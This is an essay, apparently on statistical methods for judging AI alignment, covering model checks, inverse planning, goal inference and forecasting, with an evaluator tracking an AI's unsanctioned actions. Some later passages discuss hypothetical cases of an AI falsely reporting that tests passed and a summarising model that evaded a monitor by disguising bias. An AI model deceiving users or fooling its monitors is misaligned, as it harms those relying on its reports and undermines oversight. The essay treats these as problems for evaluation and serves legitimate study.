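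They support this with their own research. In a study of American voters, they first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that it didn't, and a revised model found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In an earlier study of electoral redistricting, Gelman and a colleague assumed that redrawing the districts shifted the partisan bias of every state legislature by the same amount. Again a graph showed that the model didn't fit, and they rejected it with no alternative model in mind. Redistricting turned out mainly to reduce the bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

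The traditional Bayesian reply, which Gelman and Shalizi quote from a textbook by Schervish, is that an analyst who is willing to consider other hypotheses should include them in the prior. This works well in the two-context example. Suppose the observer had reserved 1% of her prior for "the two contexts have different rates, and I have no idea what they are", and split the rest between "aligned" and "misaligned". After the same 200 tests, the reserved hypothesis would have had a posterior above 99.9%, so she wouldn't have needed a separate check.

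In a 2013 reply to Gelman and Shalizi, the psychologist John Kruschke also argued that posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian. One way to defend this view is to treat a check as an informal comparison with a more flexible model that nobody has written down.

Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct. They also point out that a comparison between models can depend heavily on parts of the prior that hardly affect the estimates. If the observer treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally probable, her results favour two separate rates over one shared rate by 4.5 to 1. If she limits the rates to between 0% and 20%, her estimates barely change, but the odds rise to about 22 to 1. Gelman and Shalizi would rather build a larger model that includes the competing models as special cases than choose between them. A model with two adjustable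 rates, for example, includes both "aligned" (1% and 1%) and "misaligned" (20% and 20%).

I think the Bayesian reply is right whenever the observer can write down the better hypothesis in advance. For the check, she only has to name a feature of the data, without giving a probability to everything the system might do. But she does have to think of the feature. If she never recorded which tasks involved goal conflict, she couldn't calculate the gap between contexts.

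### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, which makes the test lenient. The single-rate model above would have passed a check on the total for any data. Le's proof about choosing an exponent describes another check that the data can't influence. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a dispute over whether posterior predictive checks have too little power to be useful, and they cite several proposed modifications. They add that all sides want these checks to provide a way to reject a model without a specific alternative.

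The simplest remedy is to fit the model to some of the data and check it on the rest. If the observer estimates a single rate of unsanctioned actions from her ordinary tests, she gets 2.9%. Given that estimate and its uncertainty, the chance of 12 or more such actions in the 100 goal-conflict tests is about 1 in 200.

She should also use new data if she chose the statistic after looking at the results. Transcripts of an AI system's behaviour have many features she could test, such as the length of the task, the tools available and the wording of the instructions. If she tests a hundred of them, she can expect about one to give a 1-in-100 surprise even if her hypothesis is true.

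### Some failure is certain

With enough data, every false hypothesis fails some check. Suppose the observer hypothesizes a rate of 2% on ordinary tasks and the real rate is 2.1%. After 180,000 tests, the count will be about three standard deviations above the expected number, though hardly anyone would care about the difference between the two rates.

Gelman and Shalizi don't think this counts against checking, because they already know the model is false. They check it to learn how it fails and whether the failure would undermine the conclusions they care about. *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), from Gelman's blog, also distinguishes checking a model from testing a hypothesis in order to reject it. For an AI system, this means deciding beforehand which errors matter. A company with a 5% limit could check whether the number of unsanctioned actions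 in each context is compatible with a rate below 5%, and ignore the difference between 2% and 2.1%.

A hypothesis can also pass because the test was weak. Suppose the observer runs only ten tests of each kind and rejects "aligned" if she sees two or more unsanctioned actions. At the system's real rates, "aligned" passes 58% of the time. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have detected an error if there was one. This test is not severe, so passing it gives very little support to "aligned".

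### After a failed check

A failed check doesn't supply a replacement hypothesis, though it can point towards one, as the gap between contexts does. Even when it doesn't, the analyst learns that something is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of physicists around 1900, who had enough anomalies, such as the orbit of Mercury, to know that Newtonian physics had a problem before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics ...* (2024), also from Gelman's blog, argues for methods whose failures are obvious, because a ridiculous answer is useful if it makes the analyst go back and fix the model.

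Somebody may have to act before a better hypothesis is found. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes a decision-maker who fears that the true model is missing from her list and hedges against this. She hedges less when a model has explained past observations well. Her behaviour can then cycle as her confidence in the model rises and falls. For someone using an AI system, hedging could mean keeping a human in the loop on goal-conflict tasks until a hypothesis passes the checks on those tasks.

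Before checks of this kind can be run on rival accounts of an AI system's aims, somebody has to make the accounts precise enough to simulate. *Propensity Inference* came fairly close to such a check by comparing its regression with the best possible forecast, but it checked a summary of the behaviour, not rival accounts of how the systems make decisions. The LessWrong post that split the "hot mess" failures into three kinds proposed a test of rival accounts but reported no results.

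### Adding a hypothesis after seeing the data

After a check fails, the usual next step is to enlarge the model. Armstrong (2025) reviews work on misspecification in statistics and econometrics and notes that much of it expands the wrong model until one can defend the result as correct. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, because a hypothesis that wasn't on the list has a prior of zero.

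Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism to get around the problem. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) describes several versions. In the "silent" version, every probability is relative to the current list of hypotheses. When a new hypothesis arrives, the observer gives it whatever posterior she likes and scales the others down in proportion. In the "hybrid" version, she sets aside part of her prior at the start for hypotheses nobody has thought of yet. She gives each new hypothesis a share of this reserve and calculates its posterior as if it had been on the list from the beginning.

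Ordinary Bayesian forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the true hypothesis is on the list. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that both open-minded versions can lose this guarantee, even after someone has added the true hypothesis. The guarantee still holds if new hypotheses eventually stop being added, but it can fail if false ones are added forever.

In the silent version, this is because the observer may keep giving large posteriors to bad newcomers. The hybrid version limits the priors, but a hypothesis written after seeing the data can have a very high likelihood. Suppose a coin is fair, and the observer gives "fair" 90% of the prior and holds the other 10% in reserve. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was certain to produce exactly the sequence it did, and that the next toss has a 90% chance of heads. This hypothesis gets half the reserve, or 5%. Its likelihood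 is 1, and the likelihood of "fair" is about 1 in a million, so the odds are about 58,000 to 1 in favour of the newcomer. The observer now forecasts heads with a probability of about 90%.

The next such hypothesis gets half as much prior probability, but waiting for one more toss makes up for that. This can go on forever, so the observer's forecasts keep going wrong even though the true hypothesis was on the list.

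People who read transcripts of AI behaviour could easily make this mistake. After the 200 tests, someone might propose that the system was bound to take unsanctioned actions on exactly the fourteen tasks where it did, perhaps with a story about each. That account has a likelihood of 1, which is more than 10^20 times the likelihood of even the true hypothesis, whose rates are 2% and 12%.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution prevents new hypotheses from gaining probability by fitting old data. They keep the limited reserve, but they set a new hypothesis's likelihood on past data equal to the probability that the observer's own forecasts gave to those data. In the coin example, the new hypothesis then starts with a posterior of about 5%, which can rise only if it predicts future tosses well. They prove that, under this rule, the observer's forecasts of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities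 once someone has formulated the true hypothesis.

The rule delays support for good hypotheses as well as bad ones. If the observer adds the hypothesis of 2% and 12% after her predictive check, the 200 tests that suggested it don't count in its favour. But another hundred tests, half of each kind, would on average add 8.8 nats in its favour against "misaligned", or about 6,400 to 1. When tests are this easy to run, I think the rule is well worth following.

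Sterkenburg and de Heide prove this guarantee only for short-range forecasts and leave open whether it extends to all future events. They don't cover when to look for new hypotheses, although they suggest that the natural trigger would be a misfit between the data and the current hypotheses. The guarantee also doesn't apply if nobody ever formulates a true hypothesis about the system.

### Which wrong models survive competition

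An observer might instead keep one model at a time and replace it when another does much better. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies when such an observer keeps a wrong model. (The *American Economic Review* published a later version in 2026 as *Robust Misspecified Models*.) The person in Ba's theory chooses the best action according to her current model, sees the result and updates the model's parameters. She switches to a rival if the Bayes factor in its favour exceeds a threshold above 1, such as 20, and switches back if the evidence later favours the old model by as much.

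One of Ba's examples is an artist who chooses an effort level of 0, 1 or 2. His average sales are (effort + talent) × demand, and an effort of *a* costs him *a*(*a* + 0.5). His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. He has a fixed belief about his talent and estimates demand from his sales.

Suppose he is overconfident and thinks his talent is 2. His sales disappoint him, so he concludes that demand is low and puts in less effort. He ends up making no effort and selling 2 on average, which matches his belief that talent is 2 and demand is 1. If demand really were 1, making no effort would be his best choice. A rival model with the correct value for his talent can't forecast these sales any better than his own model.

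If he is underconfident and thinks his talent is 0, he can't settle on a level of effort. An effort of 1 brings sales of 4, so he infers a demand of 4, and an effort of 2 looks best. But an effort of 2 brings sales of 6, so he infers a demand of 3, and an effort of 1 looks best again. No single level of demand fits both results, so he eventually adopts the correct model, however reluctant he is to switch.

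The overconfident artist is in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. His model is exactly right about the results of the actions he takes, though it may be wrong about those he doesn't take. Ba proves that a model can survive against every possible rival, including the true one, only if it leads to an equilibrium of this kind and the person has some chance of staying there. The model's prior must also put a probability of more than 1 divided by the switching threshold on the parameter values that support the equilibrium, which is more than 5% for a threshold of 20. A simple wrong model can meet this condition more easily than a correct model whose prior is spread over many possibilities, so the wrong model is sometimes harder to replace.

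When the evaluator's beliefs determine which tests she runs, predictive checks can expose some of her errors but not others. If she believes "aligned" and keeps running the everyday suite, she will see about 25 unsanctioned actions in 1,000 tests. "Aligned" predicts 10, so a check on the total would reveal the problem, with a result 4.8 standard deviations too high. Suppose instead she believes that the system has the same unknown rate everywhere. Ordinary and goal-conflict tests then seem equally informative to her, so she runs only ordinary ones because they are cheaper. She estimates a rate of 2%, which is correct for the tests she runs. No check on those data will expose her mistake about goal-conflict tasks, and no rival account will predict the data better. She can discover the mistake only by running some goal-conflict tests, which her own model gives her no reason to run.

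## Can goals be inferred from a system that pursues them only in part?

People who ask whether a system is aligned usually want to know what it is trying to achieve, and they can't learn that from its rate of unsanctioned actions. They also can't apply Bayes' rule to "It wants to save its user money" as it stands, because that statement doesn't assign a probability to any action. Inverse planning provides these probabilities by adding an assumption about how the system chooses actions given a goal.

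### Inverse planning

Researchers call that assumption a planner. Once the observer has chosen one, she lists the goals the system might have, gives each a prior, and works out how probable each observed action would be under each goal. She then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Here g is a goal and a_t is the action the system took in situation s_t. When the goal is a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, machine learning researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning.

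A common choice of planner is Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

Q_g(s, a) is the value for goal g of taking action a in state s, including the action's later consequences. The rationality parameter β determines how reliably the system picks valuable actions. When β is 0, the system chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the best action.

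Suppose an AI system books flights, choosing for each trip between two tickets whose prices differ by €100. The observer considers two possible goals: saving the user money and earning commission for the booking site. She assigns €100 a value of 1. With a β of 2, the system buys the cheaper ticket 88% of the time if its goal is to save money and 12% of the time if its goal is to earn commission. Seeing it buy one cheaper ticket therefore multiplies the odds that its goal is to save money by e², or about 7.4.

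Each choice in this example moves the log odds by β nats, so the assumed β has the same effect as the exponent in a power posterior. An observer who doubles β doubles the log odds without seeing anything new.

### Failed plans as evidence

A Boltzmann planner knows the value of every action and only slips when choosing between them. Many real mistakes start earlier, because working out a good plan is hard. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume a planner with limited search:

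1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of possible future situations it will examine.
2. It explores situations that seem to lead cheaply to the goal, with some randomness about which to examine next.
3. When the budget runs out, it settles on a partial plan that leads to the last situation it selected.
4. It follows this plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, then searches again.

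In one example, a player in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. The player uses a key on the first door towards the blue gem, without realising that it needs to collect two other keys. A perfect planner that wanted the blue gem would never do this, so an observer who assumed perfect planning would rule that goal out. A planner with limited search might well do it, because opening the door brings the player closer to the gem, so the failed plan is evidence that the player wants the blue gem.

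The observer can't calculate the exact posterior, because she would have to consider every plan the player might have had. The algorithm instead keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends the plans as the player moves and gives more weight to guesses that predict the moves well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings. Three quarters of the way through each run, it ranked the true goal first in 67% to 91% of cases. A Boltzmann method did better in the simplest setting but much worse in the other three, largely because its calculations didn't converge. With advance knowledge of the paths, the Boltzmann method did better in all four settings at that stage. Much of the accuracy advantage therefore came from easier computation, not from a more realistic planner.

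Their tests with a wrong planner are more relevant to AI systems. They ran these tests in the maze, with three possible goals, and in a puzzle where the player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

| Source of the behaviour | True goal ranked first, maze | True goal ranked first, word puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| The planner the method assumes | 73% | 87% |
| Simulated reinforcement-learning agents with Boltzmann errors | 58% | 82% |
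| A perfect planner | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

Guessing would be right 33% and 20% of the time, so a false planner can still lead to the right goal most of the time. But the right goal was always on the list of candidates. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) replaces the fixed list with goals generated from the observed behaviour. For example, when a player puts the letter *i* on top of *n*, the method generates the word "pink" as a possible goal.

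### One goal, two kinds of trip

Now suppose the booking system buys the cheap ticket on 90% of domestic trips and 50% of international ones. The observer sees 100 trips of each kind, with 140 cheap tickets in total, and fits a single β to all of them. With a value gap of 1, the best fit is

$$\beta = \ln \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

She reports that the system tries weakly to save money on every trip and buys the cheap ticket 70% of the time, a rate that is wrong for both kinds of trip. She is also very sure that saving is the goal. If she uses this β for both goals, each cheap ticket adds 0.85 nats to the log odds of "saving" over "commission", and each expensive one subtracts 0.85. The total is 68 nats, or odds of about 3 × 10²⁹ to 1 in favour of "saving".

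The fitted β depends on the mix of situations, just as the two evaluators' estimates of a single rate do. It would have been about 1.5 if 80% of the trips had been domestic, and about 0.3 if 20% had been.

A predictive check would expose the problem, since both counts are more than four standard deviations from the predicted 70. She could then fit a separate β for each kind of trip and get 2.2 for domestic trips and 0 for international ones. These values forecast both rates correctly, but they don't explain why the system stops saving money on international trips. The Boltzmann formula always multiplies β by the value, so the system's choices reveal only the product of the two. At least three accounts give exactly the same probabilities:

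| Account of the system | Value of the cheap ticket over the dear one (domestic, international) | β (domestic, international) |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to save money but can't make sense of international fares | 1, 1 | 2.2, 0 |
| It wants to save money on domestic trips and doesn't care on international ones | 1, 0 | 2.2, 2.2 |
| It wants commission and plans backwards, except on international trips, where it chooses at random | −1, −1 | −2.2, 0 |

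The accounts predict different results when the developer improves the planning. If the system can't make sense of international fares, better planning will lead it to buy cheap tickets everywhere. If it doesn't care about the cost of international trips, it will keep choosing those tickets at random. If it wants commission but its faulty planning has led it to act against that goal, it will start buying expensive tickets.

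### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that more data alone can't separate these accounts. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its argument applies to anything that acts.

An observer who knows a system's policy knows what the system would do in every possible situation. To infer its goal, she tries to split the policy into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into that policy. Every reward function can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always follows the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. If she builds an assistant to serve the goal she infers, she can't rule out that it will do at least half as badly as the worst possible assistant.

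Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue that a preference for simplicity makes matters worse:

1. Any pair that fits determines the policy, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
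2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into an absurd pair. For example, the reward function can give 1 point for whatever the system actually does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair is about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A sensible pair has to contain more information, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

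The observer would therefore tend to conclude that the system wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake. The observer can't even use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits equally well and needs very little extra code, as in the account of the system that wants commission and plans backwards.

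The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about people. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a sensible account of human planning would have to include facts like this. People also disagree about which choices are rational. The other steps depend on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

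### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would suffice.

Inverse planning makes strong assumptions of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did well with human players partly because they allowed only goals such as reaching a gem, and only planners that try to reach the goal. This excluded a player who wants to avoid the blue gem but chooses actions that lead to it. These assumptions seem fair for people in a maze, but whether an AI system has such goals and tries to reach them is part of the question.

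Another reply is to learn the planner from data, either by using examples in which the goal is already known or by assuming that the planner is close to Boltzmann-rational. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties, as Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A developer can give an AI system tasks with known goals, but she still has to assume that the system plans the same way when it pursues goals she doesn't know about.

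One could also treat apparent irrationality as the best use of limited computing power, which would restrict the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach for humans but object that it seems extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they don't.

I think the most useful reply for AI systems is that an observer can run experiments that test a specific assumption. Suppose she assumes that extra time to reason makes the booking system better at pursuing its goals. If the system can't interpret international fares, more time should raise the 50% rate, but if low cost isn't one of its goals, the rate should stay the same. The result is only as reliable as the assumption, which isn't obviously safe. Hägele and colleagues found that language models' errors became less consistent with longer reasoning.

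### Which mistakes about the planner are harmless?

Any planner simple enough to use will be wrong in some respect, so it helps to know which errors still allow the observer to infer the right goal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this mathematically. They assume the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that exactly reproduces the behaviour under her assumed planner. They then ask whether this reward function ranks all policies as the true one does or, less strictly, has the same best policies.

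| What an observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner gets wrong | What the inferred reward function is still sure to get right |
|---|---|
| The value of β | The ranking of all policies |
| The probabilities of actions, provided that the best action in each situation is still the most probable | The best policies |
| The discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count | Neither |
| The dynamics, which are the probabilities of each action's consequences | Neither |

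The maximum causal entropy planner, another standard choice, trades reward against randomness. An observer who assumes this planner can tolerate a wrong weight on randomness in the same way that one who assumes a Boltzmann planner can tolerate a wrong β. An observer who assumes a perfect planner has no such protection against any error.

A wrong β is tolerable only if the real β is the same in every situation. Suppose the booking system's goal is always to save money, but it buys the cheap ticket on 90% of domestic trips and 60% of international ones. An observer who assumes a β of 2.2 everywhere infers that saving €100 is worth 1 on a domestic trip and 0.18 on an international one. She is right that the system prefers cheap tickets on both, as the theorem guarantees, but wrong about how strongly. If the international rate is 50%, she infers that the system has no preference on those trips,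 and if it is 40%, she infers that the system prefers the expensive ticket.

Assuming the wrong discount rate can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a system values a lasting repair at 2 and a quick fix at 1, but the repair takes ten steps and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. When the system chooses, the repair is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70, so it tends to choose the quick fix. An observer who has the right β and sets the value of the quick fix at 1, but assumes a reduction of only 1% per step, infers that the system values the repair at 0.77. She would then expect the system to choose the quick fix if both results were available immediately, when it actually prefers the repair. Nobody knows what discount rate to assume for a language model, or whether discounting applies to one at all.

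### Small errors in the planner

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an almost correct discount rate does not guarantee an almost correct reward function, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed in their 2023 paper. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount rate or dynamics are even slightly wrong, no standard planner can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

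An example shows why. Suppose a reward function gives the system an extra 900 when it arrives in some situation and takes away 1,000 one step later. If each step multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, the later loss is worth exactly 900 on arrival, so the two changes cancel and don't affect how the system should act. An observer who assumes 0.9 therefore can't tell whether the reward function includes them. But if the real figure is 0.91, the loss is worth 910 on arrival, and the system has a reason worth 10 to avoid the situation. If both changes were a thousand times larger, that reason would be worth 10,000. The error has no upper limit because the changes can be any size.

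A model of the dynamics might assume that an action succeeds half the time. Under that assumption, a reward of 1 whatever happens has the same average as a reward of 1,001 for success and −999 for failure. If the real chance of success is 51%, the averages are 1 and 21.

Small errors in the observed behaviour cause a similar problem. If the booking system buys the cheap ticket on 50.1% of international trips, a Boltzmann observer infers a slight preference for saving. At 49.9% she infers the opposite goal, a slight preference for spending, even though the policy is almost identical. Skalse and Abate prove that no planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann planner, can guarantee a nearly correct reward function when the observed policy may be slightly wrong.

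Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also find that small, maliciously chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner, so better planners would reliably lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of the main assumptions is hard to interpret and may not usually hold. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by ten creates a large distance without changing what the system should do, while two very small rewards can be close together and have opposite signs.

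The negative theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but don't show that ordinary inferences usually fail. An observer who considers only three gems has excluded strange loans from the start, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions can remove some of their counterexamples. The restriction helps only if the true reward function is among those that remain, and someone studying an AI system may not know whether it is.

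Less exotic mistakes about how a person plans can also distort inferences about their goals. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare inference that assumed the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann planner. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a short-sighted person could see only the nearer of two rewards and walked towards it. An observer who assumed a Boltzmann planner concluded that the farther reward couldn't be much better.

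### Options the system never considered

The observer also has to know which options the system was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

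A mistake of this kind can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the booking system's search tool shows it tickets for €300 and €400, and it buys the €300 one. With a β of 2, the purchase gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for "saving" over "commission". But if the observer wrongly believes that the system chose from tickets for €200, €250 and €300, the same purchase gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for "commission", because she thinks it bought the most expensive ticket.

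Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal and a robot infers how much she dislikes lava and long routes. They measured how much reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong options. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake. The average loss was at most 0.23, except when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option and also didn't know about some of the options she had. In that case, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7.

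They also prove that some mistakes about which options the person had cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and each set is as likely to be the real one as the one the robot assumes, the expected loss is zero. They suggest that an unsure robot should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst type of mistake less likely. An observer of an AI system could reduce the problem further by recording which tools and search results the system had, though this wouldn't show which options it considered.

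### Goals and beliefs of language models

None of these accuracy figures was measured on a language model whose real goals were known. Recent work has used language models mainly to build the planner. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a written description of a situation into a set of possible goals, beliefs and actions. A separate program then does the Bayesian inference. The results matched human judgments better than OpenAI's o3 model did when asked directly. But the characters being observed were simple, such as a student looking for a food truck, and the researchers scored the method by its agreement with people, not with a known goal.

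Language models are hard to interpret because the observer is unsure of both their goals and their beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps to predict the third. Biologists can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from what it does, but observers of a language model see only its actions.

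Suppose a coding system tells its user that a program passed its tests when it failed. The system may think the program passed and want to inform the user, or know that it failed and want to mislead him. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of making the statement in either of these cases, and a 10% chance if it knows of the failure and wants to inform him, or thinks the program passed and wants to mislead him. If an observer starts with all four combinations equally probable, she will still assign a 50% probability to the system wanting to mislead after seeing the statement. A hundred more such statements wouldn't change that probability, as long as the system's belief and goal stayed the same.

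If she is 95% sure that the system knows the program failed, one statement raises her probability that it wants to mislead to 86%, and many statements would raise it towards 95%. Her confidence about the goal therefore depends on her confidence about the belief. Smith and colleagues explain why the belief is hard to establish. A language model's apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt, and it may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. In a conversation, there may also be no action that contradicts what it says. If a person claims to have no money and then pays for dinner, the payment shows what she really believed, but a chatbot that makes two contradictory statements doesn't show which one it believes.

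Knowing how a system was trained doesn't settle the question either. Smith and colleagues discuss a system that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it when a monitor caught it mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been planning to deceive the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about applicants of some nationalities without aiming to deceive anyone. To tell these apart, one would have to change what the system has reason to believe about the monitor and see whether its summaries change.

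The paper takes a pragmatic view of beliefs and goals, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. The paper also says that several attributions may predict equally well, with no further fact about which is correct. On this view, "it wants to save money" is a good description of the booking system on domestic trips and a poor one on international trips, and there may be no hidden goal that would make it simply true or false.

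### Inverse constitution learning

A single goal may be the wrong kind of hypothesis for a system that pursues goals only in part. Some developers write a constitution for their language models, a document that sets out values and how to prioritise them when they conflict. Inverse constitution learning is a proposal to use a system's behaviour, explanations and internal workings to infer the constitution it seems to follow in practice, which may differ from the one its developer wrote.

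A constitution can include conditions, which gives it an advantage over a single reward function with a single β. For example, "Save the user money, but on international trips put convenience first" could explain a change in behaviour that a single β would average out. The most useful result would be a set of priorities that predicts which values the system will sacrifice for which others, and under what pressure.

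The observer would still need a planner, because a constitution in English doesn't assign probabilities to actions. She could put the text into another language model's instructions and count how often that model buys the cheap ticket, but this assumes that the two systems interpret the text in the same way. Some dispositions may also be too complicated to describe in English.

Several constitutions can also fit the same behaviour. "Save money except on international trips" and "save money except when fares are hard to compare" may predict the same choices on all 200 trips if every international fare was hard to compare. The observer could distinguish them by offering the system pairs of tickets with easily compared fares for international trips. If it buys the cheaper ticket about 90% of the time, its earlier choices depended more on how hard the fares were to compare than on the destination.

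## Should one forecast behaviour instead of inferring goals?

If two constitutions for the booking system predict the same choice for every ticket it will buy, an observer who only wants to predict its purchases doesn't need to choose between them. She could go further and stop trying to infer the system's goals. A good forecast of how often it will take unsanctioned actions, and on which tasks, may be all she needs to decide where to use it.

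### Dawid's prequential approach

Some statisticians put forecasts at the centre of their subject. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called this the prequential approach, short for "predictive sequential". To compare several hypotheses, an analyst goes through the data in order:

1. Before each observation, she works out what each hypothesis forecasts, using only the earlier observations.
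2. When the observation arrives, she scores every forecast.
3. At the end, she prefers the hypothesis with the smallest total loss.

Scoring forecasts with the log loss ranks two fixed hypotheses the same way as Bayes' rule from even odds, because the log odds are one hypothesis's lead in log score. But the forecasters don't have to be hypotheses about how the system works, and nobody has to claim that the one with the best score is true. A forecaster could be a rule of thumb, or a second language model that reads each task and guesses what the first will do. *Prequential probability* (2009) states Dawid's prequential principle that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, and ignore the strategy behind the forecasts.

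In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid says he sees little point in drawing conclusions about an unknown mean if nobody will ever find out whether they were right. He would rather make statements that observations can test. His colleague Dennis Lindley used to recommend concentrating on the Roman letters (the data, x and y) instead of the Greek ones (parameters such as θ). For an AI system, that would mean forecasting the outcome of the next test instead of inferring whether the system is aligned. Dawid took many of his ideas from weather forecasters, who he thought were doing more sensible things than statisticians. He also admits that his principle is rather vague, and doubts that it affects what many people do.

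The observer who ran 100 tests of each kind saw 2 unsanctioned actions on the ordinary tasks and 12 on the goal-conflict tasks. Besides "aligned" and "misaligned", she can include two forecasting rules that start by treating all rates of unsanctioned action as equally probable and update as results come in. After k unsanctioned actions in n tests, the probability that the next test produces one is forecast as (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the first forecast is 50%. One rule keeps a single estimate for all tasks, and the other keeps a separate estimate for each kind.

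| Forecaster | Total log loss over the 200 tests |
|---|---|
| "Aligned" (always 1%) | 66.3 |
| "Misaligned" (always 20%) | 64.0 |
| One running estimate | 53.8 |
| A running estimate for each kind of task | 52.3 |
| The real rates (2% and 12%) | 46.5 |

Each running estimate beat both hypotheses by more than 10 nats, even though it started with no information and its early forecasts were bad. The total scores don't depend on the order of the results.

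Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to most of the data and tests it on the rest, resembles the prequential approach. But *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that a prequential analyst forecasts each outcome exactly once and never uses later data to forecast earlier data. In cross-validation, two observations can each contribute to the forecast of the other. *Prequential Analysis* describes this as an indirect form of the bias that comes from testing a method on the data used to fit it.

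Dawid's work in this area began with calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain, and similarly for her other forecasts. Calibration can be too easy. Someone who forecast a 7% chance of an unsanctioned action on all 200 tests would be perfectly calibrated, since 14 of them had one, but she would be too pessimistic about ordinary tasks and too optimistic about goal-conflict tasks. Dawid also proved that forecasters eventually agree if they are well calibrated within parts of the sequence as well as overall. Without that condition, someone who always says 7% and someone who says 2% for ordinary tasks and 12% for goal-conflict tasks could disagree forever.

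### A guarantee that needs no true hypothesis

Bayesian updating has a guarantee of its own as a forecasting method, and it holds even if every hypothesis is false. Suppose the observer forecasts each test with the average of her hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current posteriors. Multiplying her successive forecasts together gives the probability she assigned to the whole sequence of outcomes, x₁ to xₙ:

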